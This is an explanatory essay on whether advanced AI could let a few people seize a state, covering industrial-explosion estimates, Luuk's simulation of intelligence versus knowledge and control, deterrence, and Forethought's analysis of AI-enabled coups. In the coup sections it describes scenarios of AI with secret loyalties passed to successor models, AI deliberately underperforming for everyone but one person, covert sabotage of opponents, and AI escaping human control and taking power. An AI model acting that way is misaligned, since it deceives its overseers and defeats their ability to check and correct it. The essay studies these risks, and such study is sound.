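Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast industry could expand if it reinvested its output and robots did the work. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Assuming no new technology apart from the AI and robots themselves, it estimates a doubling time of roughly one year, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction delays. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces one worker at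 $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Growth would be slower at first, because the automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects economic output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, it would pass ten million a year in a little under five years. Epoch AI assumes that human managers and engineers run the expansion, so capable AI might speed it up.

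In the podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. First AI directs human workers, then come robots that reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. The first phase requires only people willing to follow instructions for pay, not a breakthrough in robotics.

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that people freed from other work could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Natural resources set a distant limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could provide a hundred times the energy people now use. With present designs, the panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated resources. Miners would have to use much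 poorer ores, or engineers would have to find substitutes.

Binder's figures make very fast growth plausible if machines can do all the physical work, but no robot has come close to showing this. Even then, growth would not necessarily favour whoever led in AI. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, but a four-month lead, closer to the present gaps between AI companies, means only about 26% more. A country that began with a third of its rival's industry would need a lead of more than a year and a half to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that authoritarian states might grow faster, because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. A state that was behind in AI could therefore still end up with more industry. Mines, power stations and factories are also hard to hide, so a small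 group would have difficulty building them without the support or control of a government.

### Cortés and the Aztecs

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison is popular because the conquistadors were so heavily outnumbered. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men.

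However, the Spaniards conquered Mexico with local help. The Aztecs drove them out of the capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of them. Cortés recovered in the territory of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and returned with tens of thousands of local allies. By then smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor. Pizarro arrived after an epidemic and at the end of an Inca civil war. The Spaniards were also no more intelligent than the people they defeated, but they had steel, horses and ships that other people had developed over centuries. That advantage fits Robin Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge better than it fits the idea of a superior mind.

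The analogy still has some value despite Cortés's allies, because a group with superintelligent advice could also look for discontented factions and offer them a deal, and intelligence should help it find them. The epidemics are harder to count as evidence, since Cortés didn't plan them. The examples also leave out failures. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons, and only four survived. Portugal used better ships and guns to dominate trade routes in the Indian Ocean, but it did not gain control of the large inland states. These cases show that small forces can sometimes win against huge odds, but not how often.

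### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, describes more precisely what a clever system would lack by dividing its ability to affect the world into three parts. Intelligence is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one proposes hypotheses that pass the test more often. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it can take with its present permissions, tools and physical access.

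Luuk scores each ingredient from 0 to 1 and combines them as

competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term covers new discoveries, which need all three. Archimedes, however brilliant, could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that came later. KC covers known procedures, which someone of ordinary ability can follow. C covers power that works without much understanding, such as that of a mediocre ruler who inherits a police state and can do immense harm with it.

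Luuk presents the formula as a way to keep track of these routes, and it isn't evidence that control matters most. Rewriting it as C(1 + K + IK) shows that, with control and knowledge fixed, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases competence by at most half. That limit comes from the choice of formula. In reality, an intelligent system or its owner would also try to gain knowledge and control over time.

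The argument about time uses six conditions, where "fast" means from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists (T1).
2. It either has the critical knowledge already (T2a) or lacks it (T2b).
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it fast (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
4. It turns the knowledge into control over something catastrophic, either fast (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
5. Together, the knowledge and control make it able to cause a catastrophe (T5).
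6. It uses that ability harmfully at once (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold, along with either T2a or both T2b and T3a. Luuk describes three possible routes. In "disaster waiting to happen", a dangerous system already exists behind a narrow barrier, and the AI only has to get past it. In digital escalation, the AI both learns and seizes control in software. In physical innovation, the AI has to invent something new and test it in the real world, so T3a usually fails, which rules out a fast catastrophe by this route.

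A small group could still take control by a slower route, such as one that took two years to make it unstoppable. Its members might also start with money, employees, data centres or a government office. An owner who can grant an AI system permissions may get past barriers that would stop a system without them.

### What the simulation found

Luuk then simulated agents that search for useful discoveries among 100 real hypotheses and, in most scenarios, several hundred worthless ones. Some discoveries become available only after the agent has made others. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. The probability is 0.1 for a "regular" agent, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for a perfect "oracle". Each test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent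 is.

If s is the share of available hypotheses that are productive, the superintelligent agent finds its next productive one faster than the regular agent by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1s) / (0.1 + 0.9s)

The factor is about 1.7 when half of the hypotheses are productive and 8.3 when one in a hundred is. It approaches 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1, as the productive share s approaches zero. Intelligence saves time that would otherwise be spent on bad ideas, so the most it can save depends on the ratio of the two agents' intelligence levels.

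The simulated times to complete all the discoveries, averaged over 100 runs, stay under this limit:

| Scenario | Regular | Super-intelligent | Oracle | Regular compared with superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no worthless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times as long |
| Most knowledge available, many worthless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
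| Digital, with authorisation barriers | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation barriers | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Luuk sees a dilemma for believers in fast takeoff. Superintelligence has little to speed up when most ideas work, and although it helps a great deal when most fail, it must still wait for the tests. Even the oracle needs 902 units of time in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

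The barriers are points where an agent must wait for authorisation. In the digital domain, they make the superintelligent agent take nearly five times as long, but the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, because it wastes so much time even without them. The superintelligent agent is still almost three times as fast. The simulated barriers cannot be bypassed, whereas a real attacker might bribe an official or find a flaw in the software.

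### Can better thinking shorten the tests?

The physical scenario is slow mainly because Luuk set its tests to take 100 times as long. The result therefore depends on the assumption that intelligence couldn't shorten experiments. Luuk calls this assumption the model's strongest structural commitment and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. He argues that researchers would first have to develop and check those instruments, which also takes time.

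That initial delay could be small compared with the later savings. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent takes about 1,000 units of time, roughly the length of ten tests. If the first two tests led to a method that made the other eight ten times as fast, the total would fall to 280 units. This would still be slow if a test took a month, but the length of a test would no longer set a fixed minimum on the total time.

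The ninefold limit on the advantage from intelligence is no better established. It assumes that human scientists choose the best available hypothesis 10% of the time, a figure nobody has measured. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that did so 0.9% of the time, the limit rose to 100-fold and the simulated advantage to as much as 55-fold. He points out that the oracle is at most 1.12 times as fast as the superintelligent agent, and concludes that greater intelligence would add little. But both agents choose from the same list of hypotheses, so the comparison can't show how much a system would gain by thinking of new ones or by finding a general theory that settles many questions at once.

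The agents also run one test at a time. With enough laboratories, an organisation could test many ideas in parallel and would depend less on choosing the right ones. Luuk replies that some tests have to wait for the results of others, and that large-scale testing requires resources and permission. This is a good reason to doubt that a few people with a clever program could quickly transform technology, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large company or a state could, because it may already have the laboratories.

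Power also depends on relative speed, but Luuk leaves competitive races out of the model. If a superintelligent state needed a year for research that took its rivals almost nine, it could build up a huge advantage even if it couldn't invent anything new within two weeks. The physical bottleneck is therefore a strong argument against sudden supremacy through new physical inventions, but a weak one against supremacy gained over several years.

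### From a capable model to a changed world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a broader reason to expect delay. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates capability from power, the ability to change one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses an example to trace the path from AI capability to social change. A language model is a capability, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Some people then learn to make simple apps with the editor, and society might reorganise itself around highly personalised software, but only much later. Progress can stall at any stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century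 technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They argue that recursive self-improvement wouldn't remove such obstacles, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

They add that these limits *should* lie outside it, so their view is partly a recommendation, which a government could ignore by removing a safety rule or giving an AI system direct access to weapons. They also decline to predict what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it was when they wrote.

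Critics think proponents of the "normal technology" view underestimate how different AI is from earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* accepts the proponents' points about unreliable benchmarks and slow adoption in safety-critical fields, but argues that they still understate AI's impact. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because they could fit into existing jobs. On this view, slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it.

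The argument about adoption is strongest when millions of firms and people across an economy have to change how they work. It applies less to a single determined organisation, which doesn't have to wait for society to adapt. Anthropic, a developer using its own AI, handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. An army would probably be slower, because it has to train people, buy equipment and trust the system with lives.

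### Limits on prediction

Some forms of power may be out of reach for any mind because the world is too hard to predict. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially, so it eventually ruins any forecast. After about ten days, for example, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

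More precise measurements extend forecasts of a chaotic system only a little. If the error doubles every day, making the first measurement a thousand times as precise adds only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from removing the initial error completely. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson suspect that chaos also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, lasting control over a person. They acknowledge that scientists don't know how chaotic the brain is as a whole.

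Readers of the article replied that an agent can often steer events without predicting them far ahead. A good pinball player can't calculate the ball's path for the next minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Likewise, people build roofs to deal with bad weather. One reader answered that steering requires continued contact, so a person who got away from a manipulative AI might recover. But someone seeking political power would rarely need to predict an individual's thoughts. Ordinary rulers control populations with surveillance, rewards and threats, and respond when people do something unexpected.

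Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained human teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that the available information limits accuracy, and that good teams are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes training and tools, including AI. But if only one group has the best tools, everyone else has to compete without them.

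### Where software is enough

All these brakes are weaker when the target is digital. A program can test thousands of attacks on a copy of another program without building anything, and a successful attack can spread in seconds. Luuk accepts this exception, citing machine-speed financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems. The remaining protection is a barrier that software can't cross alone, such as a physical key or approval from several people.

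Some people argue that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk replies that the attacker must also get enough information and access to use the flaw, and must act before the defenders respond. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found cryptographic weaknesses that had always been there, which makes it more plausible that a superintelligence could find such flaws. Neither company has revealed whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses in practice, so it remains unclear whether finding a flaw would be enough to gain control. Governments already treat AI hacking as a strategic matter. According to Binder, the United States briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release.

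Digital attacks can also do physical damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. But its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment and reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges, and the attack delayed the Iranian programme without ending it. A group that could cut off a country's electricity would still need people or machines on the ground to govern it, for as long as it wanted to keep control. It might get these by paying or threatening people online, or by taking over an organisation that already has them.

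### How rival states might respond

A group that sought power over the whole world would also face states with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as drones or a cyberattack that destroyed their infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove that threat.

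AI might make a nuclear monopoly possible in several ways. Better sensors and analysis could locate every missile submarine (a "transparent ocean") or every mobile launcher on land. A missile defence system might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. An attack that destroyed 98% of an arsenal of 500 warheads would leave ten, enough to destroy several cities. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy, so even a superintelligence would have to rely on simulations and partial tests. Nuclear deterrence is therefore one of the strongest obstacles to world domination, though AI could weaken it by compressing decades of military research into a few years.

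Rivals might not wait for that to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will threaten to sabotage any project that could give one of them complete dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, attack its data centres online or, as a last resort, bomb them. It would have reason to do so whether it expected the rival to control the AI or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree in advance on how they would escalate, open data centres to inspection and build them far from cities.

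They mention two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both also weaken their case, because neither attack happened and both countries built the bomb. Leaders may hesitate to start a war over an uncertain danger, especially against a nuclear power.

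*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could lead to military escalation. Cyberattacks are the least dangerous form of sabotage, but AI projects may become very good at resisting them. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

Rivals also have to notice the danger in time. Satellites can show them a new data centre, but not a better algorithm running on existing chips. If most of the gain came from software within a few months, a government might not learn that a project had become dangerous until it was too late to sabotage it. An industrial explosion would be much easier to detect.

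Deterrence between states also does little to protect people from a takeover of their own government. Foreign powers have strong reasons to stop an attempt at world domination, but they are much less likely to risk war over a president or company taking control of their own country.

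## How could a few people seize a state with AI that obeys them?

Foreign governments are unlikely to stop a takeover, so the country's own people would have to. Every ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to obey. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

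Subordinates can also turn on a ruler. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, the political scientist Steven Feldstein said that between the end of the Second World War and the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power to rivals inside their own regimes. Capable subordinates are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates, which leads their governments to make worse decisions. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, as Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

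AI that was both highly capable and completely obedient would remove the trade-off. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if such AI existed, including in established democracies. They consider AI that surpasses the top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Nobody has such AI today. They identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

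### Open loyalty

An army is hard to misuse partly because thousands of soldiers would have to go along. If robots replaced them, the robots' obedience would depend on how a developer had trained them, and the same training could apply to every robot at once.

A leader might want obedient AI without planning a coup. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a military buying robots during a crisis. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey presidential orders. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. So in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order, and a president who had only wanted a reliable army could later use them against parliament.

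Telling the robots to obey the law would not fully solve this. In a constitutional crisis, courts, legislators and the president may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system may not know enough to judge. Armies also have good reason to distrust a weapon that decides for itself which orders are lawful, because it could refuse too often to be useful in war. But a weapon that always defers to its commander offers no protection against that commander.

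### Secret loyalty

An AI with a secret loyalty would act like a human spy, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, developers could already train a model to hide its aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a major AI system would also have taken so much technical work that other employees would probably have noticed.

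Automated AI research could let a company's chief develop new AI systems with few people watching. Once one generation of AI was loyal to the chief, it could build the same loyalty into the next. An army might then test a new system thoroughly before buying it and still miss a loyalty that someone introduced several generations earlier.

Detection methods should improve too, and the authors don't claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or may not get to see the training data.

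### Exclusive access

The third danger is that a few people might use much better AI than everyone else has to outmanoeuvre them, even if no army or government has adopted AI widely. If many people had equally good AI, they could keep each other in check. A chief executive could demand access to unreleased models without the usual monitoring, and a president could do the same on grounds of national security.

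Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A company chief whose research AI openly obeys him or her can order it to put secret loyalties into later systems. If the chief also has exclusive access to the best AI, outsiders are less likely to find those loyalties. A secretly loyal system can also deliberately perform badly for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its real abilities.

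This is how someone who runs a company but has no soldiers might gain control of an army. But a long plan gives people more chances to discover it. The hidden loyalty has to survive each round of training, pass every test and go unnoticed by everyone who still works on the system. The plotters could also be wrong about whom the AI obeys. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the authors write, the plotters might hold power only until the AI takes it for itself.

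### Which routes need a fast takeoff?

Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to a coup, and most of them don't depend on foom.

| Route | Must the armed forces already use autonomous AI? | Must AI progress be very fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one leader | Yes | No |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Yes | No, but a large technical lead makes the loyalty harder to find |
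| Someone hacks military AI | Yes | Not necessarily, but the attacker needs far better AI than the defenders |
| A group secretly builds its own forces | No | Yes |
| A conventional coup, or the gradual removal of checks on a leader | No | No, though exclusive access to strong AI would help |

A very fast takeoff would at first rule out some of these routes. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, no army would have had time to replace many of its soldiers with robots. A takeoff lasting ten years would give armies that time, but also give legislators and courts longer to react.

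Fast AI progress matters most for a secret build-up of weapons. Raising a private army currently requires employing many people for a long time, and someone would report it. Forethought argues that AI could do both the design and the manufacturing, leaving no human workers to reveal the plan. This is the least convincing route because the group would need hidden factories and power stations as well as a large lead in AI.

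Exclusive access can also arise without foom. Training costs might rise until only one or two companies could afford to compete, or a government might merge all advanced AI development into one national project. The authors think such a project could have a lead of many years.

### A company chief

The head of an AI company can influence an AI system before anyone else uses it. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes how this influence might be enough to seize power, even though the CEO commands no troops and has no legal authority over the public.

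The story is a variation on AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the AI systems escape all human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI development and the company's chief becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. In Alex Kastner's story, the chief acts sooner. Before the government steps in, a model called Agent-4 is already secretly loyal to the chief, though it seems to follow the company's published rules. The president then sets up an oversight committee, which reduces the chief's visible influence but doesn't discover the loyalty. A later model, Agent-5, slightly sabotages the chief's opponents and slants the media it controls, never by enough for people to notice.

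For this to work, several things have to be true:

- AI does most of the company's research, so few employees can notice a hidden change.
- Alignment works well enough to give a model a chosen loyalty, which it passes on to its successors.
- Neither the company's own tests nor the government's reveal the loyalty.
- The company stays far enough ahead that the government and other institutions rely on its AI.
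- The AI becomes so good at politics that small, hidden interventions decide who rules.
- The chief wants to rule and decides to try.

The AI Futures Project states the last assumption openly and lets readers judge how dubious it is. Kastner calls the scenario "one plausible story among a few" that seem roughly equally likely.

One reader of the LessWrong version objected that slight sabotage and slightly biased media would hardly make anyone a dictator. The reader softened this objection after others pointed out that Agent-5 is vastly better at politics than any human. That answer makes the story consistent, but the story then depends heavily on a level of political skill that nobody has observed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of persuasion, the chief would need to use more obvious methods, and more people would have a chance to resist.

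### A military commander

A commander attempting a coup already has weapons and troops, and needs other units not to intervene. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Even attempted military coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

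AI could weaken that expectation. If robots made up part of the army, their commander would need to win over fewer colleagues. Even an army of humans might come to rely on one AI system for strategic advice. In one of the report's scenarios, officers take control of such a system and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so people who might have resisted see no point in trying.

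However, the commander depends on others to build and maintain the AI. Running a country is also harder than seizing its capital, because strikes and civil disobedience can make it ungovernable after a coup. AI workers might eventually make strikes ineffective, but a military commander is unlikely to control most of the economy's AI.

### A head of government

A head of government has the strongest position of the three, with lawful authority over soldiers, police and officials. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them investigate many more people, including their opponents. An AI system trained to obey would also carry out bad orders that an official could delay, refuse or reveal to a journalist.

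But most governments have to get advanced AI from private companies, which can set conditions. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tested how far such conditions limit a government. The undisputed facts are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

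American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

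The department held that private companies shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, later accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

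On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a legal category meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Several agencies began to comply the same day.

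The judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures in March. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She ruled mainly for Anthropic on August 27. The evidence showed that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract. She confirmed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

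The ruling did not restore the relationship. A government lawyer said the department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would likely appeal and that Anthropic was fighting another designation, under a different law, in a second court. Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

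Both sides in this dispute had a reasonable concern, and nobody was attempting a coup. A government that can force a company to remove every limit on its AI has removed one check on itself. But a company that could switch off an army's AI, or approve its operations one by one, would have the kind of power people worry about company chiefs having.

The dispute also shows that a company's refusal is a weak check without help from others. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms, and the company couldn't see how the department used Claude or stop the department from breaking them. Courts did limit the government's methods, but the final ruling took six months, which would be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

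The US government can also pressure AI companies in other ways. Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, describes how it barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable in June, three days after the release. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. A government that can shut down a company's main product within days has a lot of influence over that company, even if it can't train the AI itself.

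### Can AI replace a dictator's henchmen?

Political scientists who study dictatorships are more sceptical than Forethought about obedient AI. In *The AI Autocrat*, an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier accept that dictators are trying to escape the loyalty-competence trade-off by using AI to watch or replace their subordinates.

A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was monitoring. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both are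 only statements of ambition.

Gunitsky argues that a ruler who replaces thousands of officials with AI will depend on the engineers who maintain it. The essay calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer could hide a threat from the ruler or delay a warning while a rival prepared to seize power, and the ruler wouldn't understand the system well enough to notice. The Russian government already seems to know how much it needs its computer specialists. When many fled after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and let them avoid conscription.

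Gunitsky and Forethought may disagree less than they seem to. Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, whereas Davidson and his co-authors describe a time when AI does that work too. Even Anthropic still needs its engineers. Further automation would reduce their number, but it would also give each remaining engineer more power until the last one became unnecessary. A ruler might never reach that point safely, because the same engineers would have to build the system that replaced them and could make it secretly loyal to themselves.

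Most dictators would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the giant data centre that is central to the Emirates' plans. The June export controls showed that the US government can cut off foreign users at very short notice. An AI-enabled coup is therefore most worrying in the countries that build the leading systems. In *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in AI. The new ruler would still have to deal with other nuclear powers.

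### Mistakes, bad data and enforcement

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, raise a different doubt, about whether AI can identify a ruler's enemies in advance. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. If that threshold is low, the police arrest many harmless people, which can provoke a backlash, but raising it means they miss more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering can't remove this choice.

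The difficulty is worst when real plotters are rare. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and 5,000 of them are plotting against the government. The following numbers are only illustrative:

| Setting | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of plotters, wrongly flags 1% of everyone else | 4,950 | 50 | about 500,000 |
| Catches 50% of plotters, wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else | 2,500 | 2,500 | about 5,000 |

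With the first setting, only about one in a hundred people the system flags is a plotter, while with the second it misses half the plotters. A more accurate system would make the choice easier, but it would still flag some innocent people and miss some plotters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that regimes swing between the two settings, tightening control at sensitive moments and then suddenly loosening it. In their example, China's zero-covid policy, local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, until nationwide protests broke out in November 2022 and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks. This shows that harsh enforcement can backfire even in a state with extensive surveillance. But the lockdowns were a public policy that affected everyone, so the episode is weak evidence of how well AI can pick out individual opponents.

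Repression may also spoil the data that AI learns from, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. *Marginal Revolution's Will AI boost autocratic regimes? (2023)* reproduces the abstract of a study of Chinese censorship, which found that AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Accuracy fell more during crises, when people revealed their real opinions, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

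Even a ruler who knows exactly who the opponents are needs people to arrest them, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that those people can still shirk, defect or disobey. But Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials have long protected democracy by leaking, delaying or refusing to cooperate, and that AI surveillance could help autocrats find and remove those who do. AI can also help a regime's opponents. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) note in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that activists use it to organise and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption.

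These doubts apply strongly to today's AI and dictatorships. They would be much weaker if robots could make the arrests and a ruler no longer cared how the public reacted. They are also more about keeping power than seizing it, since a group that needed to control a capital for only a few days wouldn't have to predict what millions of people were thinking.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also argues that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Governments, companies and voters might each make choices that seem sensible at the time, and a few people could legally end up with most of the power.

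One way a few people could seize a state is by becoming its main source of revenue. Governments funded by oil often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. Forethought suggests AI could have a similar effect. If a handful of AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its leaders would have less reason to care whether ordinary people were prosperous or content. Workers would lose influence too, since a strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' jobs.

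A few people could also seize a state after its official work has steadily moved to AI, because officials who no longer do a job can't refuse to do it, even if nobody replaced them for that reason. Nathan Sanders and Schneier report that the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, about 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. The count doesn't show how much authority each system has, and many uses may be routine.

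A coup at least gives people a specific moment when they can resist. In 1991, the KGB officers knew what the order to storm the parliament meant. If power shifts through thousands of contracts, staff cuts and software updates, no single decision may seem serious enough to refuse. People could still reverse the shift as long as elections, courts and a free press worked and the government still relied on enough human officials to carry out a change of policy. If it relied on too few, people might not find out until they tried to change the policy.

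## Why is the scenario called speculative, and how likely do people think it is?

People who call the scenario speculative may mean that nothing like it has happened before, that it requires several steps to all go the same way, that its most important numbers are extrapolations or guesses, or that some of the people who tell the story gain from it. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

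### No precedent

No AI system has gone from human ability to far beyond it in every field, and nobody has used one to seize a state. Early predictions also did badly. Good guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, James O'Sullivan points out that since the mid-20th century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks this timeline is convenient because it is short enough to justify investment now and long enough to postpone accountability. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust new ones, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI could speed up its own development once it was good enough.

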